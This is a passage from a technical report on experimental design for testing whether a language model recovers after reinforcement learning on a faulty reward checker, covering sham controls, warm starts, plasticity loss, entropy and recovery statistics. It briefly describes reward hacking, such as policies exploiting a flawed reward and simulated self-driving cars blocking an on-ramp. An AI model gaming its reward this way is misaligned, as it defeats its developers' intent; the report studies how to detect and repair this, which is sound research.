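Training an image classifier or a small robot controller from scratch usually means starting with random weights. For a language model, it usually means starting from the checkpoint saved just before reinforcement learning, because a model with random weights could not write a correct answer for the checker to reward.

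Earlier training may have made that checkpoint slow to learn. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that too much of this training leaves a model hard to improve with reinforcement learning. The model's gradients are large, but they don't move the weights effectively or raise performance much. A fresh start from such a checkpoint would be slow, which would make the corrective run look better than it should. If the experimenter has an earlier supervised checkpoint, a second fresh start from there would reveal the problem.

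### Choosing a reward that teaches nothing

The simplest sham reward is a coin flip for each answer. A constant reward would give GRPO nothing to learn from, so the sham run would differ little from a fresh run started later.

A sham run that assigns rewards by coin flip can still update the weights far more than the wrong-reward run it is supposed to match. With four answers per question, a coin flip gives mixed rewards in 87.5% of groups. Once the model has learned to satisfy a faulty checker, the checker accepts nearly every answer, so almost none of the groups are mixed and the weights barely move.

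An experimenter could fix this by recording how many answers the faulty checker accepted in each group. The sham run would accept the same number in its corresponding group, but choose them at random. (Researchers who study animal learning call this a yoked control: one animal receives rewards on the schedule that another animal earned.)

An uninformative reward can also affect a model's performance. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, random rewards alone raised a Qwen model's score. The experimenter should therefore test the sham run at the switch, as well as afterwards, to see whether its score has already risen.

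### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is a held-out score of 0.80, fixed before the runs begin. The experimenter tests each model every 20 steps and counts the threshold as reached once two tests in a row score above it, so one lucky test isn't enough. The recovery ratio is each recovery time divided by the fresh start's time.

| Run | Steps on the true reward to reach 0.80 | Recovery ratio |
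|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 300 | 1.0 |
| After the sham reward | 420 | 1.4 |
| After the wrong reward | 480 | 1.6 |

The corrective run needs 180 more steps than the fresh start. The sham run needs 120 more, although it learned nothing about the answers from its reward. So 120 steps of the corrective run's delay are attributable to earlier training in general, and only the remaining 60 to the wrong reward. Without the sham run, an experimenter would have attributed all 180 to the wrong reward.

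Going back to the original checkpoint takes 300 steps and continuing takes 480, so going back takes less training, whatever caused the delay. The developer can therefore choose without knowing this split, but it matters for a claim about wrong rewards in general, or for deciding whether a better checker would have prevented the problem.

The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the sham run had needed only 250 steps, earlier training would have saved 50 steps and the wrong reward would have added 230, more than the whole observed delay. The smaller part is also harder to measure. If recovery times vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 40 steps and each condition has five runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 25 steps. The total delay of 180 steps would still be clear, but the 60 steps due to the wrong reward would be only 2.4 standard errors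 from zero.

### Does earlier training slow a language model down?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured how earlier training affects later learning when nothing about the earlier training was wrong. They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and discarded it. They reset the optimizer each time and did not decay the learning rate, so neither old optimizer state nor a falling learning rate can explain a slowdown.

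More training on other languages at first mostly helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but it eventually made every model worse at learning the language. The decline began right after the first cycle for the two smallest models, but only after the seventh for the model with 83 million parameters. Earlier training can speed up or slow down later learning, depending on how much there was, so an experimenter can't correct for its effect with a standard figure.

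The changes were small, with the largest model improving by a little over 1.5% before its decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured them by the area under the curve of prediction errors during the Vietnamese training. This measure needs no threshold, but it combines the pace of learning with the level reached. The researchers compared each model with itself after the first cycle rather than with an untrained model, so even a declining model may still have learned faster than a new one.

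Most experiments on wrong rewards involve far less training. For example, a run of 500 steps, with 256 answers per step and 1,000 tokens per answer, produces 128 million tokens, about 0.3% of a single cycle. On this evidence alone, a language model's sham run might differ little from its fresh start. But reinforcement learning changes a model in other ways than predicting text does, and nobody seems to have measured the difference directly.

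### Warm starts that learn fast and end lower

Much of the interest in the after-effects of ordinary training comes from the 2019 experiment that Berariu and colleagues later extended. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams warm-started image classifiers by training them on half of a dataset before training them on all of it, and compared them with fresh networks trained on all the images from the start. Both groups fitted the training images equally well. On held-out images from CIFAR-10, a common type of network scored 74.4% after a warm start and 78.0% after a fresh one. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%.

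Every label in the first phase was correct, so faulty data could not explain the gap. If those labels had been wrong, an experimenter without a sham run could easily have blamed them for the whole gap. Even a few passes through half of the images did some harm. Logistic regression, a simple model whose training has a single best solution, was not significantly harmed, which is expected if the starting point determines which of many solutions a network finds.

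When Ash and Adams added images 1,000 at a time, warm-started networks, which continued from their previous weights, trained much faster than networks retrained from scratch after each addition. But their held-out accuracy fell further behind as the data grew. Ash and Adams also tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate, and some let the warm-started networks close the gap. These networks caught up by forgetting the first phase. Their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights, and they took about as long to train as fresh networks.

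Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, which they called shrink and perturb. Before the second phase, each weight becomes

new weight = λ × old weight + a small random number,

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.6, the networks matched the accuracy of fresh ones and still trained much faster. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about the images it has already learned, so the old images and the new ones again have a similar influence on the updates.

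Later work has narrowed the original finding. Lyle and colleagues found that a higher effective learning rate in the second phase can close the gap. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) concludes that modern networks can generally still fit the training data after a warm start but do worse on new data. Warm starts are also not always fast. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025), networks that simply continued training were slower and less accurate than networks retrained from scratch, but shrink and perturb made them faster and more accurate.

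### Fast recovery is not full recovery

Recovery speed and the final ceiling can therefore vary separately, which gives four outcomes for a corrective run:

| | Same ceiling as the fresh start | Lower ceiling than the fresh start |
|---|---|---|
| **Faster than the fresh start** | The earlier phase left something useful and no harm in the score. Continue from the current weights. | A head start hides lasting harm. Continue only if a quick, slightly worse result is good enough. |
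| **Slower than the fresh start** | The earlier phase caused a delay. Going back to the original checkpoint is cheaper. | The earlier phase harmed both speed and final performance. Go back to the original checkpoint. |

Ash and Adams's warm-started networks belong in the upper right cell. The networks that simply continued training in *Same accuracy, twice as fast* belong in the lower right. Shrink and perturb moved both kinds of network to the upper left. If the sham run ends at the same lower ceiling as the corrective run, the loss comes from earlier training in general, and the wrong reward added nothing to it.

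The upper right cell is the easiest to misread, because the same run can look faster or slower depending on the threshold. Suppose a fresh start follows the smooth curve from the first section, with T = 150, rising from a score of 0 toward 0.90. The corrective run begins at 0.50, because it still has some ability, and approaches 0.84 at the same pace.

| Threshold | Fresh start (steps) | Corrective run (steps) | Recovery ratio |
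|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 165 | 52 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 269 | 199 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 330 | 321 | 0.97 |
| 0.83 | 383 | 529 | 1.38 |
| 0.85 | 434 | Never | None |

The corrective run reaches a threshold of 0.75 in about three quarters of the time the fresh start takes, but the fresh start overtakes it at about step 335 and ends 0.06 higher. Reporting only the recovery time at 0.75 would therefore make the damage look mild. The corrective run's pace is the same in every row, and the comparison changes with the threshold because that run starts ahead but has a lower ceiling.

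Reporting the recovery ratio at several thresholds, and the score at the moment of the switch, prevents most of this confusion. If the ratio keeps rising past 1 as the threshold approaches the fresh start's ceiling, the corrective run may have a lower ceiling, though only longer training or a careful fit can confirm it. If the corrective run had a head start and no lower ceiling, the ratio would gradually approach 1 from below.

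A recovery threshold based on the training tasks would miss a lasting loss of accuracy on held-out data. A warm-started classifier quickly regains nearly perfect accuracy on its training images, but it may never match the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on held-out images.

### Runs that never reach the threshold

If a run has not reached the threshold when an experiment ends at step 1,000, its recovery time is unknown but greater than 1,000. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Researchers often mishandle it by dropping the run, which leaves only the successes in the average, or by entering 1,000 as its recovery time, which counts it as recovering at the last step. Both mistakes make recovery look faster than it was.

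For example, four of six corrective runs recover at steps 400, 440, 480 and 620. A fifth runs out of computing time at step 500, and the sixth is still below the threshold at step 1,000. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for survival times, handles this by updating the share of unrecovered runs only when a run recovers, and by counting only the runs still under observation:

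- At step 400, one of six runs recovers, so the unrecovered share is 5/6, or 83%.
- At step 440, one of the remaining five recovers, which leaves 67%.
- At step 480, one of four recovers, which leaves 50%.
- At step 500, one run drops out. The share stays at 50%, but only two runs are left.
- At step 620, one of these two recovers, which leaves 25%.

The median recovery time is 480 steps, and an estimated 25% of runs would still be below the threshold at step 1,000. Counting both unfinished runs as failures would give 33%, and leaving both out would give zero. The estimate is valid only if the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to its chance of recovery. If the experimenter cancels runs because they seem unlikely to recover, the remaining runs will be the more likely ones, and the estimate will be too optimistic.

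A well-known claim of permanent damage is based on an experiment that ended without showing whether the agent would eventually recover. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates each action's future reward. The algorithm stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. In a condition called heavy priming, the agent collected only 100 data points, trained on them for 100,000 updates and then resumed normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new data points, and the researchers described the overfitting as unrecoverable.

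Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the experiment on a simpler task, spinning an object with a simulated finger. They primed agents on 1,000 data points for between 25,000 and 100,000 updates. They found that agents could still learn after priming but took much longer, and more priming usually meant a longer delay before learning began. Some agents got stuck. Because the task was easier and the first sample ten times larger, this does not prove that the robot of Nikishin and colleagues would have recovered, but it shows why their result should be stated as "no recovery within about a million steps".

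### Is the harm in the weights or in the data?

An agent that learns from its own experience can fail to recover because its weights are in a bad state, or because its poor behaviour keeps producing experience that no agent could learn from. Nikishin and colleagues separated these causes using an agent that made nine updates per step of experience and performed badly. They gave a new agent the same settings, random weights and a replay buffer that started with everything the failing agent had collected. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance.

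The data were therefore good enough to learn from, and the harm had to be in something the new agent did not inherit. This was mostly the old agent's weights, but also its optimizer's running averages, which Hussing and colleagues later linked to the failure. The new agent also had the whole buffer from its first update, while the old one had received it gradually. A stricter test would train a copy of the failing agent on the same full buffer for the same number of updates, so that the two agents differed only in their internal state.

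Nikishin and colleagues used the test as a treatment, periodically giving some or all of the network's layers new random weights while keeping the buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the average of the middle half of scores from 501 to 656 for soft actor-critic, and from 569 to 762 for a method that learns from images. In one task where the original agent already did well, the score dropped at each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps. This quick recovery depended on the stored data, since emptying the buffer as well was very harmful. The speed of recovery after a reset is therefore evidence about the data the agent kept, and can't be used to judge the weights it lost.

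The buffer still contains the old rewards, so the experimenter must rescore it with the correct reward before using this test. If a reset agent then learns well from the rescored data while the unreset agent stays behind, the harm was in the weights. If both fail, the problem may be the data, because a policy that spent its time exploiting a flaw in the reward may have recorded hardly any examples of doing the real task. The experimenter would then give both agents data from a clean control.

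GRPO normally keeps no such buffer. A language model writes new answers at each step, so returning it to an earlier checkpoint replaces both the weights and the data. To keep the data, experimenters would have to save the damaged model's answers, rescore them and train the earlier checkpoint on them. Resets can help language models when training reuses the same data many times. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reports gains across model sizes in training on preferred and rejected answers, including 7.6% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Even with resets, performance declined when the method reused the data as many as ten times.

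### Why do resets work?

Nikishin and colleagues attributed the damage to overfitting, meaning that the agent learned its first experiences too well and then ignored later ones. Hussing and colleagues disagree, because an overfitted critic should at least be right about the experiences it has seen, and the critics in their priming experiment greatly overestimated the future reward even for those. Such large errors take a long time to correct. Hussing and colleagues prevented the problem by rescaling the critic's internal features to a fixed length, and an agent with this change began learning immediately after 100,000 priming updates. Because the change was in place during priming, this result shows how to avoid the damage, not how to repair it.

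A 2024 survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that researchers have generally moved from the overfitting explanation to causes they can measure, such as units that no longer respond to any input, growing weights, and features that are too similar. Inflated critic estimates cannot explain slow recovery under GRPO, because GRPO has no critic. The reset test can still be used with GRPO, but the original explanation of why resets work may not hold there.

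Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested resets on agents that received noisy observations. Resets helped on the two harder of three tasks, and their relative advantage grew with the noise. Scores were relative to the best method at each noise level, so the advantage in raw points may not have grown. The relative advantage did not grow when the noise affected the agent's actions instead. In the hardest settings, runaway critic estimates did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity. None of these agents had a noisy reward, so the study supports using resets under noise in general but is only indirect evidence about faulty checkers.

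Bordne and Biedenkapp also measured the ability to learn without using the task's reward at all. They copied the network, added a random offset to each of its current outputs, and trained the copy for a fixed number of steps to produce the shifted values. Their measure is

plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before.

The offsets are sines of random angles, so the average squared error always starts near 0.5. If training brings it down to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. In an earlier version of the test, the starting error depended on the network, so some networks had a head start. A high score at the switch gives a similar head start when recovery time is measured. A probe like this could help explain a slow recovery if it were used alongside the four runs. Low plasticity after both the wrong reward and the sham would suggest that the earlier training was the cause, whether or not its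 reward was wrong. Normal plasticity with a slow recovery would suggest that the model has to unlearn a habit.

### When the corrected reward is still wrong

A failed recovery is evidence about the weights only if the corrected reward is right. In many real tasks the true reward is unavailable, and the designer relies on a reward model or uses human judgments to repair a faulty formula. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can work for the policy that trained alongside it and still fail to train a new policy from scratch. They called for more tests that retrain policies on the finished reward.

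Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ran such a test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method starts with a flawed reward and learns a correction from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. A program made these comparisons using the true reward. In a traffic simulation, the original reward was the average speed of all vehicles, so the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp and keep other vehicles off the highway. The other tasks included setting lockdown rules in a pandemic and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes.

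After repairing the rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on them with three different random seeds. In all three tasks, these came close to the best performance achievable with the true reward. When the researchers trained for longer than they had while repairing the rewards, performance did not decline in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but it eventually got worse in the insulin task.

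These policies had never trained on the flawed rewards, so the test does not show whether a policy damaged by them would recover. It checks the corrected reward, as a fresh start does in the four-run design. If a fresh start succeeds and the corrective run does not, the experimenter can look for harm in the weights. If both fail, the corrected reward is the first thing to check.

The insulin task shows that even a successful fresh start can mislead if it is too short. A corrective run on that reward might have recovered and then declined with further training. An experimenter who had stopped the fresh start early would probably have concluded that the old damage was returning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for about as many steps as the repair used. A slow recovery may need many more steps than that, so the fresh start has to continue past the threshold for as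 long as the corrective run does.

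## What else can make slow learning look permanent?

Even with the right reward and a fair control, a corrective run can show no improvement for reasons that have little to do with what the wrong reward taught the model. The policy may have stopped exploring, the questions may be too hard to give a training signal, the network may have become slower at learning anything, or the training software may still be using numbers from before the correction. An experimenter who doesn't check for these problems can mistake slow learning for lasting harm.

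### Lost exploration

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model samples. Policy entropy measures how varied those samples are. For one token, it is −Σ p ln p over the possible next tokens, and researchers usually report the average over all tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, which falls to 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99%.

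Entropy tends to fall during training whether or not the reward is right. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning*, show that many policy gradient algorithms, the family that includes GRPO, reduce it as a normal part of training. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose entropy slid from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive an approximation for a single update:

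change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(ln π(a), π(a) · A(a)),

where π(a) is the probability of an answer, A(a) its advantage and η the step size. Rewarding an answer that the model already favors lowers the entropy, and rewarding a rare one raises it. In the run where they measured this covariance, it stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling.

Training on a wrong reward can lead the model to put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. After the designer repairs the checker, the model may still write much the same wrong answer in all eight attempts at a question. All eight earn 0, so the corrected reward has nothing to reinforce. In the logs, entropy is close to zero, the held-out score is flat, and the model solves hardly more questions in 64 attempts than in one.

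In principle this is only a delay, because a language model gives every token some probability, however small. But the sampling settings can turn the delay into a real barrier. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained with top-p sampling at 0.95, a common method that samples only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them to reach a total probability of at least 95%. If a policy gives one wrong token a probability of 97%, this setting never samples any other token there. The right answer then has a probability of exactly zero, and under Rad and colleagues' equation, learning never starts from that point.

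To check for lost exploration, the experimenter can sample several hundred answers per question from the damaged checkpoint and from the clean control at the same step, using the training run's sampling settings, and count the questions with at least one right answer. The experimenter then repeats the corrective run from the same damaged checkpoint with more exploration, such as more answers per question or a higher temperature, which evens out the token probabilities. If only the run with more exploration recovers, the ordinary run was sampling too few right answers to learn from. The clean control needs the same change, because extra exploration may raise its score too. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy (the spread of the token probabilities) and the lower limit raises it, so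 the clipping limits also have to match across runs.

### Does entropy predict the ceiling?

If training spent entropy to buy performance, an experimenter could tell a delay from a plateau by checking how much entropy was left. Cui and colleagues proposed such a relationship. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, and fitted

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

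where R is the validation score, H is the average entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. The ceiling, at H = 0, is b − a. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, for example, the score is 0.35 at an entropy of 0.6, 0.57 at 0.1 and 0.60 at zero. A run with an entropy of 0.1 would have almost nothing left to gain.

On average, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their gains in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve relating score to entropy, fitted to the first 36 steps, predicted scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. But an experimenter would still have to find out when, or whether, a run will reach a given entropy.

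The ceiling also moves when the training method changes. Cui and colleagues tried KL-Cov, which limits changes to the tokens with the largest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method with an open-source training library, KL-Cov raised the average over seven benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. The lower plateaus therefore reflected the training procedure as well as the models.

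Later studies suggest that entropy and performance may be less closely linked than Cui and colleagues' formula implies. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped sharply, then rose again and stayed near that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 ended higher than in an ordinary run. Cui and colleagues had found simple entropy bonuses ineffective, so it may matter that this one adjusted automatically. Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average score. The formula implies strongly negative correlations on every benchmark, but they found −0.89 on a programming test, +0.09 on MATH-500 and +0.42 on AIME 2024. Cui and colleagues limit their claim to runs without entropy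 interventions and say that the pattern may not be universal, so these results narrow the formula's scope more than they refute it.

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on two model sizes and found that the methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its larger model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the best run. Entropy was also higher in wrong answers than in right ones, so a falling average may partly reflect fewer mistakes. The rankings are weak evidence because each run used only one seed, but the formula does not easily explain why different methods reached such different scores at similarly low entropy. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes runs in which too much randomness obscured the learning signal, so high entropy doesn't show that training is going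 well either.

None of these studies deliberately introduced reward errors. There is less reason to trust the formula when the reward is wrong, because a policy can lose entropy by becoming certain of wrong answers. The number of questions the model can still solve when given many attempts is a more direct measure of what a corrected reward could reinforce.

### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

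Gupta and Joshi note that groups whose answers all earn the same reward are common even with a correct checker. If each answer is right with probability p, a group of eight contains no right answer with probability (1 − p)⁸. For p = 1% this is 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923, so the model learns nothing from about 92% of groups.

| Chance that each answer is right | Groups with no right answer | Groups with mixed rewards | Mixed groups per step of 64 questions |
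|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% | 4.9 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 57.0% | 36 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 63 |
| 99% | Almost none | 7.7% | 4.9 |

Groups that mix right and wrong answers are equally rare at 1% accuracy, when a run has hardly begun to learn, and at 99%, when it has almost finished. The curve looks flat in both cases, so the experimenter should log all-wrong groups separately from all-right ones to tell the two cases apart.

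Correcting the reward can make a run look worse. Suppose the model is right 1% of the time and the faulty checker accepts every right answer and a random 20% of wrong ones. About 85% of groups contain both accepted and rejected answers, so the weights keep changing, though mostly in random directions. After the repair, only 7.7% of groups are mixed. The curve stops fluctuating and goes flat, which can make it look as if the repair broke the run.

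The average success rate can also be misleading. If a 1% average comes from a few questions the model always solves and many it never solves, no group contains both right and wrong answers, and training makes no progress.

Yu and colleagues saw an extreme case in a run where they hadn't planted any reward errors. The run used Clip-Cov, another of Cui and colleagues' methods, which leaves some high-covariance tokens out of each update. The model's score on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Its answers ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, so almost none could earn a reward. Had this happened after a period of wrong rewards, it would have looked like strong evidence of permanent damage.

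One useful control is to train the original checkpoint on harder questions that it also gets right only 1% of the time. If it takes about as long as the damaged model to start improving, the scarcity of right answers explains the delay. If it starts much sooner, something else is slowing the damaged model. The experimenter can also sample 64 answers per question instead of eight, which raises the share of groups with both right and wrong answers from 8% to 47% at p = 1%. A quick improvement would then suggest that the model had lacked a training signal. DAPO's filter discards groups without a gradient, which hides the delay in a plot against training steps. With groups of eight at p = 1%, training has to generate about 13 groups for each one it keeps, so the delay appears in the number of generated tokens instead.

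### Plasticity loss

Plasticity loss is a network's reduced ability to learn after earlier training. Lyle and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the first, the network can no longer fit new training data, so its training and held-out scores would both stay flat. In the second, it fits the new data but generalizes poorly, so only its held-out score falls short.

A network can lose plasticity even if its task never changes. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained three small models on an unchanging mixture of eight languages, and all three eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The model with 27 million parameters became worse at it than when first measured after 475 billion tokens of training, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

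From the runs with one language at a time, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a rule for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters (leaving out the table that represents tokens) and T counts blocks of five billion tokens. For a billion parameters, this gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, although the rule comes from models less than a third of that size. Language models normally do most of their training before reinforcement learning begins. The clean control and the corrective run both inherit any loss from that stage, so it can make both slow but cannot by itself explain a gap between them.

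The causes of plasticity loss are still unclear. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues recorded growing weights, nearly inactive units, and attention heads (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use) that focused on almost all of those tokens or almost none. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer were nearly inactive. But no measure tracked the decline in plasticity across models. For example, the model with 12 million parameters kept losing plasticity after its fifth cycle with no rise in nearly inactive units.

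*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) lists two other proposed causes: an optimizer whose internal state favors earlier tasks, and memorization of earlier data. It also finds that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. Replacing the reward all at once may therefore make recovery unusually hard. An experimenter could test this with another corrective run that phases in the true reward over a few hundred steps.

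Earlier training can leave a network generalizing poorly, and Lyle and colleagues link this to grokking. In grokking, a network eventually replaces features that memorize its training examples with features that generalize. They conjecture that a network held back by earlier training has to make the same replacement. In their test on modular addition, raising the effective learning rate could trigger generalization at any point in training. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), it is still unclear why grokking otherwise takes so long.

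If the conjecture holds for rewards, a corrected model with a perfect training score and a poor held-out score might recover after a very long wait, or soon after researchers raise its learning rate. Late recovery is worth testing for, but the evidence is too weak to expect it, because the direct evidence for on-demand grokking comes from a very small network.

Researchers can test whether a general loss of plasticity explains the gap by using the sham run or by training throwaway copies of the damaged checkpoint and the clean control on an unrelated task. Lyle and colleagues also measure how much a network's internal features change between checkpoints. If those features are still changing, a flat score is weaker evidence that the network has reached a final state.

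### Numbers left over from before the correction

Optimizers in the Adam family, including AdamW, keep running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divide each update by the square root of the second average. A setting called β₂ controls how quickly older steps fade from that second average. At the common default of β₂ = 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps.

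Suppose gradients were ten times larger during the wrong phase than after it. With Adam's default β₂ of 0.999, updates after the correction start at about a tenth of their normal size and reach only about a sixth after 1,000 steps. At β₂ = 0.95, the value Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used, they recover to about 80% within 100 steps. Learning starts slowly after the correction and then speeds up, at a rate that depends on the optimizer rather than the task.

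The opposite case, in which the faulty checker accepts nearly every answer, is more dangerous. Gradients are then close to zero, so the optimizer's running averages shrink. When the corrected reward brings back normal gradients that point in a consistent direction, updates grow to more than six times their normal size within about a dozen steps at β₂ = 0.999, but barely exceed normal size at β₂ = 0.95. These oversized updates could damage a policy that the wrong reward had left mostly intact. Resetting the optimizer at the switch, in both the corrective run and the clean control, shows whether its old state caused the damage.

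An agent with a replay buffer may keep training on old rewards after the designer has corrected the formula. If the buffer holds a million experiences and the agent adds one per step, 90% of the buffer still carries the old rewards after 100,000 steps. Recovery speeds up as the old entries drop out, so an experimenter who measures recovery time from the correction will overstate how long the model itself needed. The experimenter can measure how much of the delay came from the buffer by repeating the run from the same checkpoint with every stored reward recalculated under the corrected formula.

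An outdated value estimate can persist even when all the data are correct, because many critics learn partly from their own predictions. In the simplest case, an agent stays in one state and repeatedly replaces its estimate V with r + γV, where r is the reward and γ the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, each update removes only 1% of the error. After 100 updates, 37% remains, and removing 95% takes about 300 updates. Meanwhile, the agent may keep choosing actions that only the old reward favored.

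An inaccurate critic shows up in the logs as a large difference between the reward it predicts and the reward the agent then collects. To test whether the critic is slowing learning, the experimenter can freeze the policy, train the critic on correctly scored data until its predictions match the rewards, and then resume training. The clean control should have the same pause. GRPO normally has neither a replay buffer nor a critic, so of these three possible causes, only the optimizer's state matters for most of the language models in these experiments.

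### Lasting harm mistaken for a delay

The opposite mistake is to report a recovery that has not happened. Suppose the corrective phase repeats the same 200 questions for 20 passes. The score on those questions climbs from 0.50 to the control's 0.90, but the score on held-out questions reaches only 0.60. The model has memorized answers, and a plot of the training score would make the damage look like slower learning.

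Jin and colleagues found a milder form of this in ordinary training. Updating the model up to four times on each batch of answers raised the training reward but improved average accuracy on the mathematics tests by less than one percentage point. The share of questions the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell.

A small set can be enough, since Jin and colleagues got comparable results from about 600 questions and about 17,000. But entropy fell as the set got smaller, so a small corrective set could also cause a loss of exploration. Training a fresh model on the same 200 questions helps interpret the result. If the fresh model also stops at a held-out score of 0.60, the set is too small to show whether the damaged model could recover. If it reaches 0.90, the set was large enough, and the damaged model's shortfall comes from its earlier training.

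A gap can also close on easy tasks while hardly changing on difficult ones. In this constructed example, 80% of the held-out questions are easy:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Corrective run at the switch | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Corrective run at the end | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

The average gap shrinks from 0.39 to 0.07, a trend that would lead to full recovery if it continued. On hard questions, the gap has only shrunk from 0.35 to 0.30.

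GRPO makes this pattern more likely. Hard questions produce few mixed groups, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that comparing answers within a group underestimates advantages on hard questions and overestimates them on easy ones. If the model solves a question 1% of the time and one of eight answers happens to be right, that answer beats the group's average by 0.875, although it beats the model's true average by 0.99. On a question that the model solves 99% of the time, a group with one wrong answer gives each right answer a lead of 0.125 instead of 0.01. (These figures leave out the division by the standard deviation, which does not change the direction of either error.)

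The experimenter can expose the problem by sorting held-out questions by the original checkpoint's success rate and reporting the gap at each level. Scores over many attempts can reveal another loss that single-attempt scores hide. Among Yu and colleagues' larger models, the one trained with DAPO had the best single-attempt score on MATH-500, but it solved 92.6% of the questions at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 94.8% for another run.

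### Is lost exploration lasting harm?

Suppose a run doesn't improve for 2,000 steps after its reward is corrected, with eight answers per question, then recovers within 200 steps when the experimenter raises the number of answers to 512. Whether the wrong reward did lasting harm depends on how much weight a reader gives to the fact that the recovery followed an increase in answers.

One can argue that the wrong reward did not damage the model and that the weakness lies in the training method. The model could still find right answers, and the experimenter only had to change a setting. Clean runs lose entropy too, and the gains from KL-Cov suggest that ordinary GRPO leaves even an undamaged model short of what it could reach.

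The counterargument is that a developer who uses the ordinary method will never see the gap close. If the existence of a repair ruled out lasting harm, hardly anything would qualify, because a developer could always give the network new weights and retrain it. This report defines lasting harm as a gap that remains after a stated length of training under a stated procedure. By that definition, the gap counts as lasting harm under the ordinary procedure, provided that a clean control trained in the same way ends higher. If the control gets stuck at the same level, the wrong reward is not the cause.

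That verdict should be reported with a description of the repair and the number of answers it used. In the example, 200 steps with 512 answers use 102,400 answers for each question slot in the batch. If the original checkpoint needs 300 steps with eight answers to reach the same score, starting over from it uses 2,400. The repair works, but it takes about 43 times as many answers as starting over, so a developer would have little reason to use it. If 32 answers per step had been enough, the repair would use 6,400, and it might be worth doing when the damaged model has other skills that the developer wants to keep.

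Even if one repair works, other ways of increasing exploration may not. A higher temperature can raise entropy by making wrong answers more varied, without making right ones more frequent. The repair has to bring back right answers so the corrected reward can reinforce them, so the experimenter should count right answers directly instead of relying on entropy.

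## How should the held-out test and the statistics be set up?

If a held-out test doesn't recognize correct answers written in a new style, a change of style can look like a loss of ability. For example, the Qwen model of Egashira and colleagues learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese, so a test that accepted only English would have shown a collapse in its accuracy.

### Building the test

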